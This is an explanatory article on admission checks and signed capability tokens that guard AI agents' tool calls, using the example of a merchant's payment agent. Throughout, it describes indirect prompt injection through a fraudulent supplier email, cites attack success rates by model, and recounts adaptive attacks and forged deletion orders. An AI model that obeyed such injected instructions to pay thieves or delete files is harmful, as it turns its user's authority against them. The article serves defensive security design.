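# Capability tokens and admission control for AI agents: checking actions before they run, and the limits of checking

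## AI agents, tool calls and access control

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a payment service, a mailbox or a command line, with little or no human input between steps. Admission control for such agents is a check outside the model that examines each proposed action before it takes effect and allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide. Some of these checks rely on capability tokens, which are signed records that permit a specific action on a specific resource until they expire. Others compute a risk score from features of the request. Most of the ideas behind these checks date from the 1960s and 1970s, when many people began to share one computer and operating systems had to keep one user's program out of another user's files.

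### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. With such a model, as Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes it, the user becomes the model's hands and carries out the suggested steps one by one. An agent has a runtime instead, an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop and executes what it proposes. Take a merchant whose agent reads supplier email and pays invoices with a function called `send_payment(recipient, amount)`. One round of the loop goes like this:

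1. The runtime hands the model a block of text: the merchant's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and everything that has happened so far, including any email the agent has opened.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments.
3. The runtime runs the function, using the merchant's bank credential. The model never needs to see the credential.
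4. The runtime adds the result to the text, and the loop starts again.

Only step 3 moves money. In many current systems, it follows step 2 automatically, so nobody can intervene between them. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes this as a case where "the decision and the execution are the same event". An admission check between steps 2 and 3 creates a point at which to intervene.

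Many runtimes reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a client inside the AI application. The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines the messages for listing and calling tools. The client sends `tools/list` to get each available tool's name, description and schema, which specifies the tool's arguments and their types. To call a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the argument values that the model chose.

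The same page requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. The protocol cannot enforce consent or tool safety itself, as TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* notes, so the developers of applications and servers are responsible for both.

Where a check runs can limit what it can examine. In the July 2026 version, requests sent over the web now carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a gateway (a program that the traffic passes through) can authorize a request without opening the message. If it reads only those two headers, it can tell that the merchant's agent is trying to call `send_payment`, but not the recipient or the amount. The server's developer can also mark some arguments to be copied into headers, if they are text or whole numbers but not if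 they use the general number type. The recipient could therefore be included, but the amount only if the developer had defined it as a whole number, such as a number of cents.

### A supplier changes its bank account

Suppose a merchant receives an email from a packaging supplier. It contains an invoice for 4,200 euros, which the merchant does owe, and a note that the supplier has changed banks and wants to be paid at a new account. The model proposes a call to `send_payment` with the new account number and the correct amount.

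The call is technically valid. The bank credential is genuine and current, the merchant gave the agent this function on purpose, the account number has the right format and the balance covers the sum. The credential establishes that the agent may make payments, but not that the merchant wants this one. That depends on whether the supplier really changed banks. Suppliers do change banks, and refusing the payment then leaves a genuine bill unpaid, but criminals send the same email. In both cases the call has the same form and names an account the merchant has never paid, so the two can't be distinguished from the call alone. The check needs a further fact, such as an entry in the merchant's own register of supplier accounts, or a person who phones the supplier.

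In the criminal's version, the email may contain an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content the agent reads that lead it to act for someone other than its user. The attack is possible because, in step 1 of the loop, the merchant's instructions and the stranger's email reach the model in one block of text, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, describes an attacker who controls content but no code. This attacker can only influence what the model proposes, and cannot alter the runtime, the tools or the policy.

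The email might instead contain a lie about a bank account and no hidden instruction. Human clerks also make payments based on such lies. The difference between a lie and a hidden instruction hardly matters for a check at the tool, because either one results in a proposed tool call. Mellafe Zuvic extends this point to models that someone has sabotaged during training.

Models differ widely in how often they follow injected instructions. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind companies use for high volumes of work, attempted the unauthorized call at an average rate of 60%, and fifteen flagship models at 19%. Rates for individual models ranged from zero for Gemini-3.1-pro-preview to 100% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, where no money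 could leave. In a separate replica of a payment agent, much like the merchant's, two of the cheaper models each attempted a fraudulent payout in all ten trials. Ten trials are few, and the flagship results suggest that stronger models resist better. But an attacker can send many emails, so even a model that rarely follows an injection may eventually attempt the forbidden action.

### The confused deputy

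A misled model can send money to a thief because the agent holds a credential that authorizes payments. Security engineers say a program has ambient authority when it can use a permission just by running, without identifying the particular grant it relies on. An agent with a standing bank credential has ambient authority over every payment the credential covers, whether the money goes to the usual supplier or a thief. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, observe that such credentials often stay valid for a whole session, meaning one continuous run of the agent. During that session, an injection has no check to defeat and only needs to redirect an agent that already holds the permission.

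The pattern gets its name from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates users' code, collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

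Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. One fix, blocking the billing file by name, would have left other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare's engineers added a system call that let a program "switch hats" to declare whose authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are single objects that each identify a file and authorize writing to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

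The merchant's agent is in the same position as the compiler. The email supplies the account number, and the merchant's credential supplies the authority to pay it. In one respect, the agent is harder to secure. The compiler was fixed code, so once its programmers had a way to declare which authority each write should use, it would have declared the right one every time. A model that has just read an injected email may declare whatever the email leads it to declare. Suresh and Gao require each request to state an intent, such as paying a bill, but because of this risk they do not treat the statement as evidence that the request is benign. They use it only to tie the permission to one of the purposes that the policy already allows.

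How much a capability helps also depends on how narrow it is. Limiting it to payments to the supplier's registered account would block the fraudulent transfer, which a general capability for "sending payments" would allow.

### Guards, lists and tickets

A panel working for the US Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could share a computer when any of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the user may do. The report draws the permissions as a matrix, with the parties that act in the rows, the things they act on in the columns, and the permitted operations in the cells. It sets three requirements for the reference monitor, and each also applies to AI agents.

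The mechanism must be tamper-proof, so nothing the model writes may change the merchant's policy. Mellafe Zuvic goes further and excludes any policy element that derives from model output at any stage, even during the drafting of the rules. The system must also invoke the mechanism every time. If the agent has a command line and can find the bank credential there, it can make a payment without passing the check on `send_payment`. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Anderson's report faulted a commercial operating system of the day because its supervisor program and supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can test its behaviour on every possible email, so it cannot serve as its own reference monitor, however well its developers have trained it to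 refuse bad payments.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned this kind of experience into eight design principles. Three of them recur throughout the work on agents:

- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime.
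- Least privilege: every program runs with the smallest set of permissions that its job requires.
- Fail-safe defaults: the starting position is no access, and the rules list what is permitted. A mistake in such rules tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly. A mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, and may go unnoticed.

Least privilege limits the harm a fraudulent email can do to the merchant. The invoice agent doesn't need to delete files or change payroll, and without those permissions no email can lead it to do either. But it does need permission to pay invoices, which the fraudulent email exploits. Removing that permission would stop the fraud, but the agent could no longer do its job. The remaining option is to limit the permission to certain recipients, amounts or occasions.

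There are two classic ways to record who may do what. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a guard at a door who looks for a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. With an access control list, the guard holds a list of the parties who may enter and the visitor proves who he is. With a capability, the visitor presents an unforgeable ticket that names the object and is itself the proof of permission. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in a design for an operating system that would let several programs share a machine. (Recent papers on agents also use "capability" loosely, for a feature that a server offers or for a tool that an agent can reach at all.)

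The choice between lists and tickets affects the confused deputy problem. At Tymshare, the operating system used a list-style check of whether the compiler was allowed to write in that directory, and it was. A ticket-style check looks for the permission that covers this particular write. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that the two approaches are fundamentally different, contrary to the view that they are equivalent. It also connects freedom from confused-deputy attacks to the integrity of information flow, which concerns whether untrusted sources can influence values that should be trustworthy. In the invoice case, that value is the account number, and its provenance (the record of where it came from) leads back to an email from outside the company.

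Agent systems mix both approaches. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that needs to connect one call with the next, for example to keep track of a shopping basket, can issue an identifier that the model passes back later. According to the MCP guidance, if the server authenticates its callers, this identifier "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization on every call, which is an example of complete mediation.

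### Deciding and enforcing

Modern designs usually split the guard into a policy decision point, which decides whether a call is allowed, and a policy enforcement point, which sits in front of the tool and lets through only approved calls. In the system Suresh and Gao built, the agent's proposed call goes to a policy engine, which issues a short-lived signed token if it approves the call. A separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the MCP server. Fernandez compares the arrangement to Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, which puts each request through a series of admission checks before anything in the system changes.

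Separating the policy engine from the gateway lets one set of rules govern many tools and keeps the component that contacts the bank simple. It also leaves a delay between the decision and the payment, during which the token may expire, the merchant may withdraw permission, or the agent may use up its allowed calls. The gateway in Suresh and Gao's design therefore rechecks all three at the moment of the call and confirms that the action and resource match the ones the policy engine approved.

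*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, treats authentication, authorization and input validation as still necessary, but warns that agents add risks that established defences do not adequately address. Much of the difficulty in designing an admission check concerns the information it receives, the state it keeps and the actions it can block.

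A check that receives only the tool's name can either allow all payments or block them all. If it also receives the argument values, it can compare the recipient with a register of known accounts. If it receives the provenance of those values as well, it can distinguish an account number that the merchant typed from one that first appeared in an email.

Ten payments of 420 euros to the same new account may each look unremarkable. Fernandez argues that a single request often contains too little information to show whether an agent is still within bounds, so the check must consult a record of earlier requests. Keeping such a record raises other problems, starting with how to decide which requests to count together.

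A check can stop only the actions that pass through it. The arguments of a bank transfer call describe the whole action, but a command line call may start a program whose later actions are never checked. Some harm involves no tool call. Mellafe Zuvic notes that a gate on tool calls does not constrain the text an agent returns to its user. For example, if the agent writes to the merchant's bookkeeper that the supplier has a new account, the bookkeeper may make the transfer by hand, and the gate has no tool call to refuse.

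## Exposing a tool versus authorizing each call

An admission check takes one proposed tool call, with its argument values, and returns a decision before the runtime executes the call. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, writes it as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, P is a signed credential that lists the agent's permissions and limits, and Π is a set of policy rules. D is the decision (allow, deny or escalate) and L is a signed log entry. Uchibeke, whose company develops a check of this kind, sets several conditions. The same inputs must always give the same decision, which rules out asking a model. Every valid request must get a decision, and every decision must be logged. The function must deny the call if the credential is invalid or the policy is missing. No call may run without an "allow". The function can't guarantee that last condition alone, because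 the runtime has to call it before every tool call and wait for the decision.

When the merchant's agent proposes to pay 4,200 euros to the supplier's new account, T contains that account number and amount. Per-call authorization means deciding whether to allow a payment with those values.

### Four controls that do less

The runtime offers the model a fixed list of tools, a control that Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. The merchant's developer includes `send_payment` and leaves out the payroll tools, and that choice applies to every later call. The list determines whether the agent can make payments, but not whom it pays. It determines even less when one tool covers many actions. For example, Stripe's documentation for its MCP server lists `stripe_api_write`, which an agent can use to create refunds, update invoices or cancel subscriptions.

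A type check compares the arguments with the tool's schema. It can stop a payment call whose amount is missing or is a word instead of a number, but a thief's account number is valid text, so it passes.

The merchant could also write in the prompt that the agent must never pay an unregistered account. Instructions like this can work well. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested prompt defences against planted orders to delete files. In one run, they cut GPT-4.1-mini's rate of forbidden deletion calls from 100% to 1%, and three other models' rates to zero. But an automated attacker that kept rewriting its text found a version that beat GPT-4.1-mini's strongest prompt defence every time, within 50 queries. A similar attacker failed against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries. So the protection depends on which model the merchant uses and on the wording of the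 attack, which the merchant can't control.

A log written afterwards can help the merchant trace a payment or notice a pattern, but by then the money has left. The log may not even show a problem. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which deals with agents that make honest mistakes, distinguishes clean failures, where an action is refused or has no effect, from silent ones, where it takes effect with the wrong result. A payment to the wrong account is a silent failure, because the bank returns the same confirmation as it would for a correct payment.

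### What common frameworks do by default

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of two general frameworks for building agents, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a fixed rule that checks the actual argument values of a call after the model produces it and before it takes effect, and that refuses by default. All three limit which tools the model can reach, but none checks the values by default.

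In LangChain and LangGraph, the dispatcher looks up the tool by the name the model gave, usually checks the shape of the input, and runs it. LlamaIndex does much the same. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but raises no security alert. The Stripe toolkit lets a developer choose the permitted actions and restrict the API key, then forwards the model's amount, currency and customer within those bounds. To confirm that LangChain doesn't authorize each call, Mellafe Zuvic fed it a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call against a mock merchant system. Mellafe Zuvic does not describe this as a software vulnerability, because the frameworks leave authorization to the developer.

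Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reported similar findings in a second audit, *Delegation Without Trust*. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They found no built-in authorization in the three frameworks and partial coverage in MCP, whose tokens work only at the server they were issued for. Both audits come from people who offer a remedy, and Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells one. But anyone can read the frameworks' code, and in November a review, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), still cited the June audit as evidence that framework defaults lag behind research designs.

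Developers can change this default. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes an optional component that pauses calls to chosen tools until a person approves, edits or rejects them. The pause can depend on a call's arguments, so the merchant could require approval only for payments to unregistered accounts. Stripe's hosted server, which the June audit did not cover, marks refunds and outgoing transfers as needing human confirmation. In its documentation, Stripe also advises users to turn on tool approval in their own client.

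Some places where a developer can attach code will not stop a call. Uchibeke lists a LangChain callback as one place to put a check, but Mellafe Zuvic warns that a callback's return value does not reliably block the call. A developer who puts a check in a callback should confirm that a refusal prevents the tool from running.

### ScopeGate and the supplier's invoice

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and the tools. It applies five stages in order and stops at the first failure. Suppose the merchant's policy covers `send_payment`, lists the registered supplier accounts as permitted recipients and sets a limit of 5,000 euros. The table traces payment of the 4,200-euro invoice through the stages, first to the registered account and then to the new one.

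| Stage | Condition for passing | Registered account | New account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy covers this tool | Pass | Pass |
| Authorization | Every restricted argument has a permitted value | Pass | Deny |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling | Pass | Not reached |
| Idempotency | The runtime has supplied a key identifying this payment | Pass | Not reached |
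| Default deny | Every earlier stage passed without an error | Allow | Not reached |

An idempotency key is a label that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. ScopeGate checks only that a key is present, so the payment service must detect repeats.

ScopeGate refuses the new account until the merchant updates the register, even if the supplier really has changed banks. It would also allow a payment of 4,900 euros to a registered supplier for goods that never arrived. The ceiling is set per tool, not per recipient, so a supplier who normally bills 50 euros could receive 5,000. Because the algorithm keeps no record of past calls, it allows a series of payments if each one passes individually.

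ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a fixed test suite. In an adaptive test, a language model received the reasons for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized attempts. Nine of the other rounds produced malformed output, and two produced legitimate calls. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These suites are useful for finding bugs. The fixed suite caught one in an early prototype, which checked whether an amount was above the ceiling and so let through a malformed value that did not register as above it. The current version checks whether the amount is a proper number within the range. But ScopeGate follows fixed rules, so an input that defeats it once will defeat it every time, and zero out of 48 is weak evidence about inputs outside the suite. Ten legitimate calls are also weak evidence about ordinary business.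 A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of all legitimate payments would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of allowing ten in a row.

Uchibeke reports a larger test, a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making forbidden transfers. At the easiest level, where the policy permitted almost everything, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, none of 879 succeeded, but Uchibeke describes the policy there as granting no capabilities and setting a limit of zero dollars. This result shows that persuading the model did not change the gate's decision, but not how well a gate separates good payments from bad ones when it has to allow some payments.

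The contest counts completed transfers, while Mellafe Zuvic's averages for 27 models (0.603 for the cheaper ones and 0.189 for the flagships) count attempts. Attempt rates also depend heavily on the wording of the injected text. GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden action in 28% of trials when the text was a crude demand for it, and in every trial when the text presented it as part of the task.

A working gate blocks any payment to an unlisted account, whichever model attempts it. How often a model attempts harmful calls still matters when the policy permits those calls, because then only the model's own judgement can prevent them.

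### A token in the prompt and a token at the runtime

A capability token is enforced only if the runtime checks for it before executing a call. Leong put a signed, expiring token in the system prompt and told the model that high-risk tools required one, but the model could ignore that rule. Separately, the runtime checked for a valid token before executing any high-risk call. When a forged record in the context contained a deletion order, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the deletion in 99 to 100% of trials, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. The runtime rejected every attempt that lacked a token.

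Leong then ran a fuller test on a real directory tree with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This time the runtime issued the tokens itself, never showed them to the model, and compared them with the file path in each call. Of 1,350 trials, 750 ended before any model ran, because the system rejected a forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record. In the remaining 600, the models tried 127 deletions without a token and 83 outside a token's permitted folder, and all of these attempts failed.

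Of those 83 paths, 34 appeared to lie inside the permitted folder but led outside it. A check that only compared the text of the path would have allowed all 34, but the sandbox's check first worked out where each path led. Payments raise the same issue if `send_payment` accepts a saved payee's name, because the check then has to look up the account that the bank will credit.

More worryingly, when the runtime held a valid token and the planted text asked for a deletion that the token allowed inside the permitted folder, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. The gate applied its policy correctly, but the policy could not distinguish a deletion the owner wanted from one an attacker had requested. The same problem arises when an email leads the merchant's agent to pay a registered supplier's invented invoice.

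Leong says the sandbox work tests whether the checks function correctly and does not estimate how well they would hold up against a determined attacker. The October 2026 version of the paper withdraws or corrects several claims in the first version. It does not include code or data, so other researchers can't yet reproduce the results.

### Keeping the policy out of reach

Authorizing each call depends on a policy that the attacker can't change. Suppose the merchant's agent could also edit the supplier register, and the gate used that register as its list of permitted recipients. The email with the false account number could then lead the agent to add that number to the register, and the gate would allow the payment. Mellafe Zuvic calls such designs circular, because the injection that corrupts the call can also corrupt the rule. The remedy is to have a person confirm changes to the register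 through a route the agent can't use, and to keep the policy fixed during a conversation.

Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model-written policy is stricter than some working designs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system called Progent, in which a language model drafts and updates the rules. A solver, a program that compares two sets of rules logically, detects any change that would expand the agent's permissions, and such changes need approval. This saves people from writing every rule by hand, but an approver has to notice when a proposed expansion is a bad idea, and the initial draft needs the same scrutiny.

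The system must also handle calls sensibly when the check itself fails. A check fails closed if it refuses the call after a timeout, a missing policy or an unreadable answer, and fails open if it lets the call proceed. Uchibeke's specification fails closed by default, but operators can switch it to fail open during development, and the log records the change. In the banking contest, 173 requests were refused because they were too malformed to evaluate.

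Failing open can be hard to spot. LangChain's approval component pauses only the tools that the developer lists, so a forgotten tool runs without review. The component also re-evaluates the condition for requiring review after the reviewer answers. If the condition is no longer met, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it. LangChain warns developers to write conditions that always return the same result for the same call. A condition that reads the live supplier register might return a different result if someone edits the register while the reviewer is deciding.

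Failing closed also has a drawback, because suppliers don't get paid if the policy service goes down on the day invoices fall due. For an agent that is merely error-prone, it can make sense to let some unclear cases through. *Look Before You Leap* allows its verifier to withhold judgement on commands it can't assess, which avoids blocking valid ones. But that paper assumes nobody is trying to get around the check. An attacker would look for those unclear cases, so a payment gate should refuse them or refer them to a person.

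### Where the check can sit

Mellafe Zuvic describes three placements for the same decision function, of which the evaluation used only the first:

- In the application, as code that runs just before each tool. It has easy access to the user and the session, but every application needs its own copy, and anyone who controls the application can remove it.
- Beside the application, as a separate program on the same machine. A fault in the agent's runtime is less likely to disable it, though both still depend on that machine.
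- At a central gateway that carries the traffic of many agents. The merchant maintains one policy in one place, but the gateway can use only the information that reaches it, and an outage affects every agent.

Any of them works only if every call with side effects passes through the check. This is easiest to ensure if the check, or a component behind it, holds the bank credential, because an agent that bypasses the check then has no credential to make a payment with.

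Speed is rarely the deciding factor, because a model usually takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to produce a call. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 microseconds per decision for a check of roughly 160 lines on a laptop. Uchibeke's remote service took a median of 53 milliseconds, not counting the network trip. The local version was slower, at 174 milliseconds, because it had to launch a separate Python process.

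### Authority outside the executing system

Moving the check to another machine doesn't determine who controls it. In *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control*, F. B. (2026) argues that permission should come from an authority outside the executor, meaning any system that can carry out the action. The document is an individual's Internet-Draft, a proposal to the body that develops internet standards, and it expired in November 2026.

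F. B. asks whether the action can proceed without an outside decision, and whether the executor can approve, skip or rewrite that decision itself. If either answer is yes, F. B. calls the arrangement a surrogate boundary. Signing the approval doesn't change that classification. If the merchant's runtime holds the signing key, a signed approval proves that a decision came before the payment, but the runtime could have signed any decision.

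By this standard, ScopeGate running inside the merchant's application is a surrogate boundary. Mellafe Zuvic and F. B. disagree about which attacker to plan for. Mellafe Zuvic trusts the application and distrusts only the model, which fits the fraudulent email, whose author controls text but no code. F. B.'s requirement matters when the runtime itself may misbehave, for instance because the agent has a command line and can edit the application's files.

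An outside authority is a second system that someone has to run and administer. The merchant has to send it the details of each payment and keep the authority's copy of the supplier register current. For a small shop with one narrow agent, the protection may not justify this work. It is easier to justify for a company whose agents can modify the software they run on.

Separation also creates a matching problem, because one system approves a description of a payment and another carries the payment out. F. B. requires the decision to be bound to the action that actually runs. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, work out what that binding involves. Their profile, EBL-Core, is a set of requirements that different products could implement. Applied to the merchant, it works as follows:

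1. A trusted component records the intent, such as paying the packaging supplier up to 5,000 euros this week.
2. The agent's proposal becomes one complete candidate action, with the exact account, amount and fee. Nothing remains to be filled in later.
3. An evaluator allows the candidate only if it fits the intent, satisfies both a fixed root policy and a changeable operational policy, and has valid evidence for every requirement. Missing, expired, unknown or conflicting evidence all lead to a refusal.
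4. A contract records the decision and everything it relied on. It doesn't yet permit a payment.
5. A separate component issues a grant for that one candidate.
6. When the agent redeems the grant, the system rechecks the conditions, uses up the grant and makes the payment as one indivisible step.

If K is the root policy, P the operational policy and ∅ an empty operational policy, the third step guarantees that

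Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅)

Day-to-day rules can only shrink the set of actions that the root policy permits. The merchant's accounts team could lower the ceiling to 3,000 euros for a month but could not raise it above the owner's limit.

The indivisible last step prevents two requests from using the same grant. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues had 32 requests try to redeem one grant at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. They also raced a cancellation against a redemption 100 times, and no payment followed a completed cancellation. These tests ran on a small in-memory program with simulated effects. A real bank transfer is harder because the merchant's grant store and the bank's ledger are separate systems that must change together.

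Wu and colleagues state that EBL-Core relies on the deployment to ensure that the recorded intent matches what the person wanted, that the evidence is true and that no other route to the payment exists. If someone has already put a thief's account into the supplier register, every step can succeed and the thief gets the money.

Another Internet-Draft, *Action Evidence Boundary* (2026), assigns the final check to the system that owns the record about to change, which for the merchant would be the bank. That system has to determine exactly what it is about to do and verify each permit or approval it received. The proposal allows for an outside authority, since the merchant's policy service could issue the approval and the bank could compare it with the transfer. But banks and other tool providers would have to accept and understand approvals from their customers' policy systems.

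## Signed capability tokens

When one system approves a payment and another carries it out, the second needs a way to check the approval. A capability token carries a digital signature for this purpose, which exposes any change made after signing. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a token contains the agent's identity, the authority that signs the grant, the resource it applies to and the limits on its use. The signing authority can be a user or another agent passing on part of its own permission.

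### A token for one payment

Suresh and Gao's AGENTCAP system and Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol (ACP) both define their tokens field by field. The table shows the fields of a token for paying the packaging supplier's 4,200-euro invoice to its registered account, and compares the two designs.

| Field | Value for this payment | In AGENTCAP | In ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The merchant's policy engine | Implied by the signing key | Yes |
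| Holder | The invoice agent | Yes | Yes |
| Action | Send a payment | Yes | Yes |
| Resource | The merchant's bank account | Yes | Yes |
| Declared intent | Pay a bill | Yes | No |
| Session | This morning's run | Yes | No |
| Expiry | 10:00:30 today | Yes | Yes |
| Call budget | 1 | Yes | No |
| Delegation depth | 0 (no passing on) | In delegated tokens | Yes |
| Payment limits | Registered account, at most 4,200 euros | No | Amount and currency, in a payment extension |
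| Signature | 64 bytes, made with the issuer's private key | Yes | Yes |

The holder field only helps if other agents can't claim the holder's identifier. In ACP, an agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, a short fingerprint computed from the key. An agent can prove that an identifier is its own by signing something with the matching private key.

Expiry and the call budget limit how much anyone can do with a token. ACP treats a token without an expiry as invalid, and Suresh and Gao's sample grant for sending money allows one call within 30 seconds. The session and intent fields prevent the agent from reusing a token in a later run or for a different declared purpose. Before signing a token, AGENTCAP's policy engine logs its decision and puts the log entry's identifier in the token, so an auditor can trace the token back to that decision.

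For the merchant, the most important difference is in the payment limits. AGENTCAP's policy engine checks where the recipient's account number came from before it issues a token, but the token has no field for the recipient or the amount. In the sample grant, the resource is `bank_account/transfers`. The gateway later compares the action and the resource, which would be the same for a payment to a thief. The design therefore relies on the wrapper (the component that passes the agent's calls along), which Suresh and Gao treat as trusted, to send the gateway the same arguments that the policy engine checked. ACP's payment extension puts a maximum amount and a currency in the token and adds a validation step for the beneficiary. EBL-Core, the profile by Wu and colleagues, ties each grant to one exact account, amount and fee.

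### Signing and checking

ACP signs a token in four steps:

1. The issuer writes the fields in a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the same data. Both designs use JSON, a text format that allows fields in any order, and a different order would give a different hash.
2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of that text. The hash is 32 bytes long and changes completely if even one character changes.
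3. It signs the hash with its private key, using a public-key method called Ed25519.
4. It encodes the signature as text and attaches it.

To check the token, the receiver removes the signature, repeats the first two steps and uses the issuer's public key to check the signature against the resulting hash. If someone has changed 4,200 to 42,000, the hash is different and the check fails. The public key can verify signatures but can't create them, so the merchant can safely give it to every tool. AGENTCAP also uses Ed25519, but it packages the fields as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format in which the signature applies to the encoded text exactly as sent, so no canonical form is needed.

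ACP requires the receiver to reject a token with a bad signature before processing any of its content. If the signature is good, the receiver still has to compare the token with the call. AGENTCAP's gateway rechecks expiry, revocation, budget, action and resource, and confirms that the agent presenting the token is the one it was made for.

Over 10,000 runs, Suresh and Gao measured a median of only 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 microseconds to verify one.

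### Stolen tokens

A bearer token works for anyone who presents it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that attackers who obtain a token from a client's storage or a server's logs can send requests that look legitimate. It recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage.

Proof of possession makes a copied token useless on its own, because the presenter must also show that it holds a particular private key. In ACP, the receiver sends the agent a random 128-bit challenge, valid for 30 seconds. The agent signs the challenge together with the request's method, its path and a hash of its body. The receiver verifies this signature with the agent's public key and deletes the challenge. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the challenge has been deleted, and can't use the signature for a payment to a different recipient, because the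 body would have a different hash.

OAuth, the framework behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, has a similar option. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* ties a token to the client's public key and has the client prove in a request header that it holds the private key. Ambekar's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (2026) proposes combining the token and the proof in a single envelope.

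This protects the merchant against someone who finds a token in a log, but not against the email with the false account number, because that email misleads the agent that legitimately holds the key. The runtime will sign the challenge for a fraudulent payment just as it would for a genuine one. The protection also fails if an attacker takes over the machine where the runtime keeps its key.

### A separate token for execution

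An agent can present the same ACP capability token repeatedly until it expires. The token contains a random number, but Fernandez notes that this does not prevent replay. ACP instead controls each action with an execution token, which the authorization engine issues after checking the capability token, the proof of possession and the risk of the request.

An execution token covers one action on one resource, expires quickly and works only once. The system that accepts it reports back to ACP, so the log records both the permission and its use. The merchant could give the agent a capability token for a day's supplier payments and still require a new decision and a new execution token for each payment.

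AGENTCAP can do much the same with one kind of token, issued for a single call and valid for a few seconds. ACP needs more messages, but it separates a general permission, which the merchant may want to grant once, from the decision on a particular payment.

### Passing authority to another agent

Suppose the merchant adds a supervising agent that divides the week's invoices among several workers. The workers need some of the supervisor's authority, but none of them should end up with more than the supervisor has. Attenuation means passing on a token with equal or narrower authority, never wider. In AGENTCAP, a token with action a, resource r, call budget b, expiry e and remaining delegation depth d can produce a child token only if

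a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

where the primed letters belong to the child. Here is a chain that satisfies these conditions:

| Holder | Payments allowed | Expires | Remaining depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 10 | 12:00 | 3 |
| Worker | 4 | 11:30 | 2 |
| Worker's assistant | 4 | 11:15 | 0 |

The worker may pass on all four of its payments, because the new token's budget can equal its own. It could not pass on five, or extend the expiry to 11:45. The depth has to shrink at every handover, so no chain can go on forever. A token with depth 3 allows at most three further handovers, and the assistant, at depth 0, can't pass its token on.

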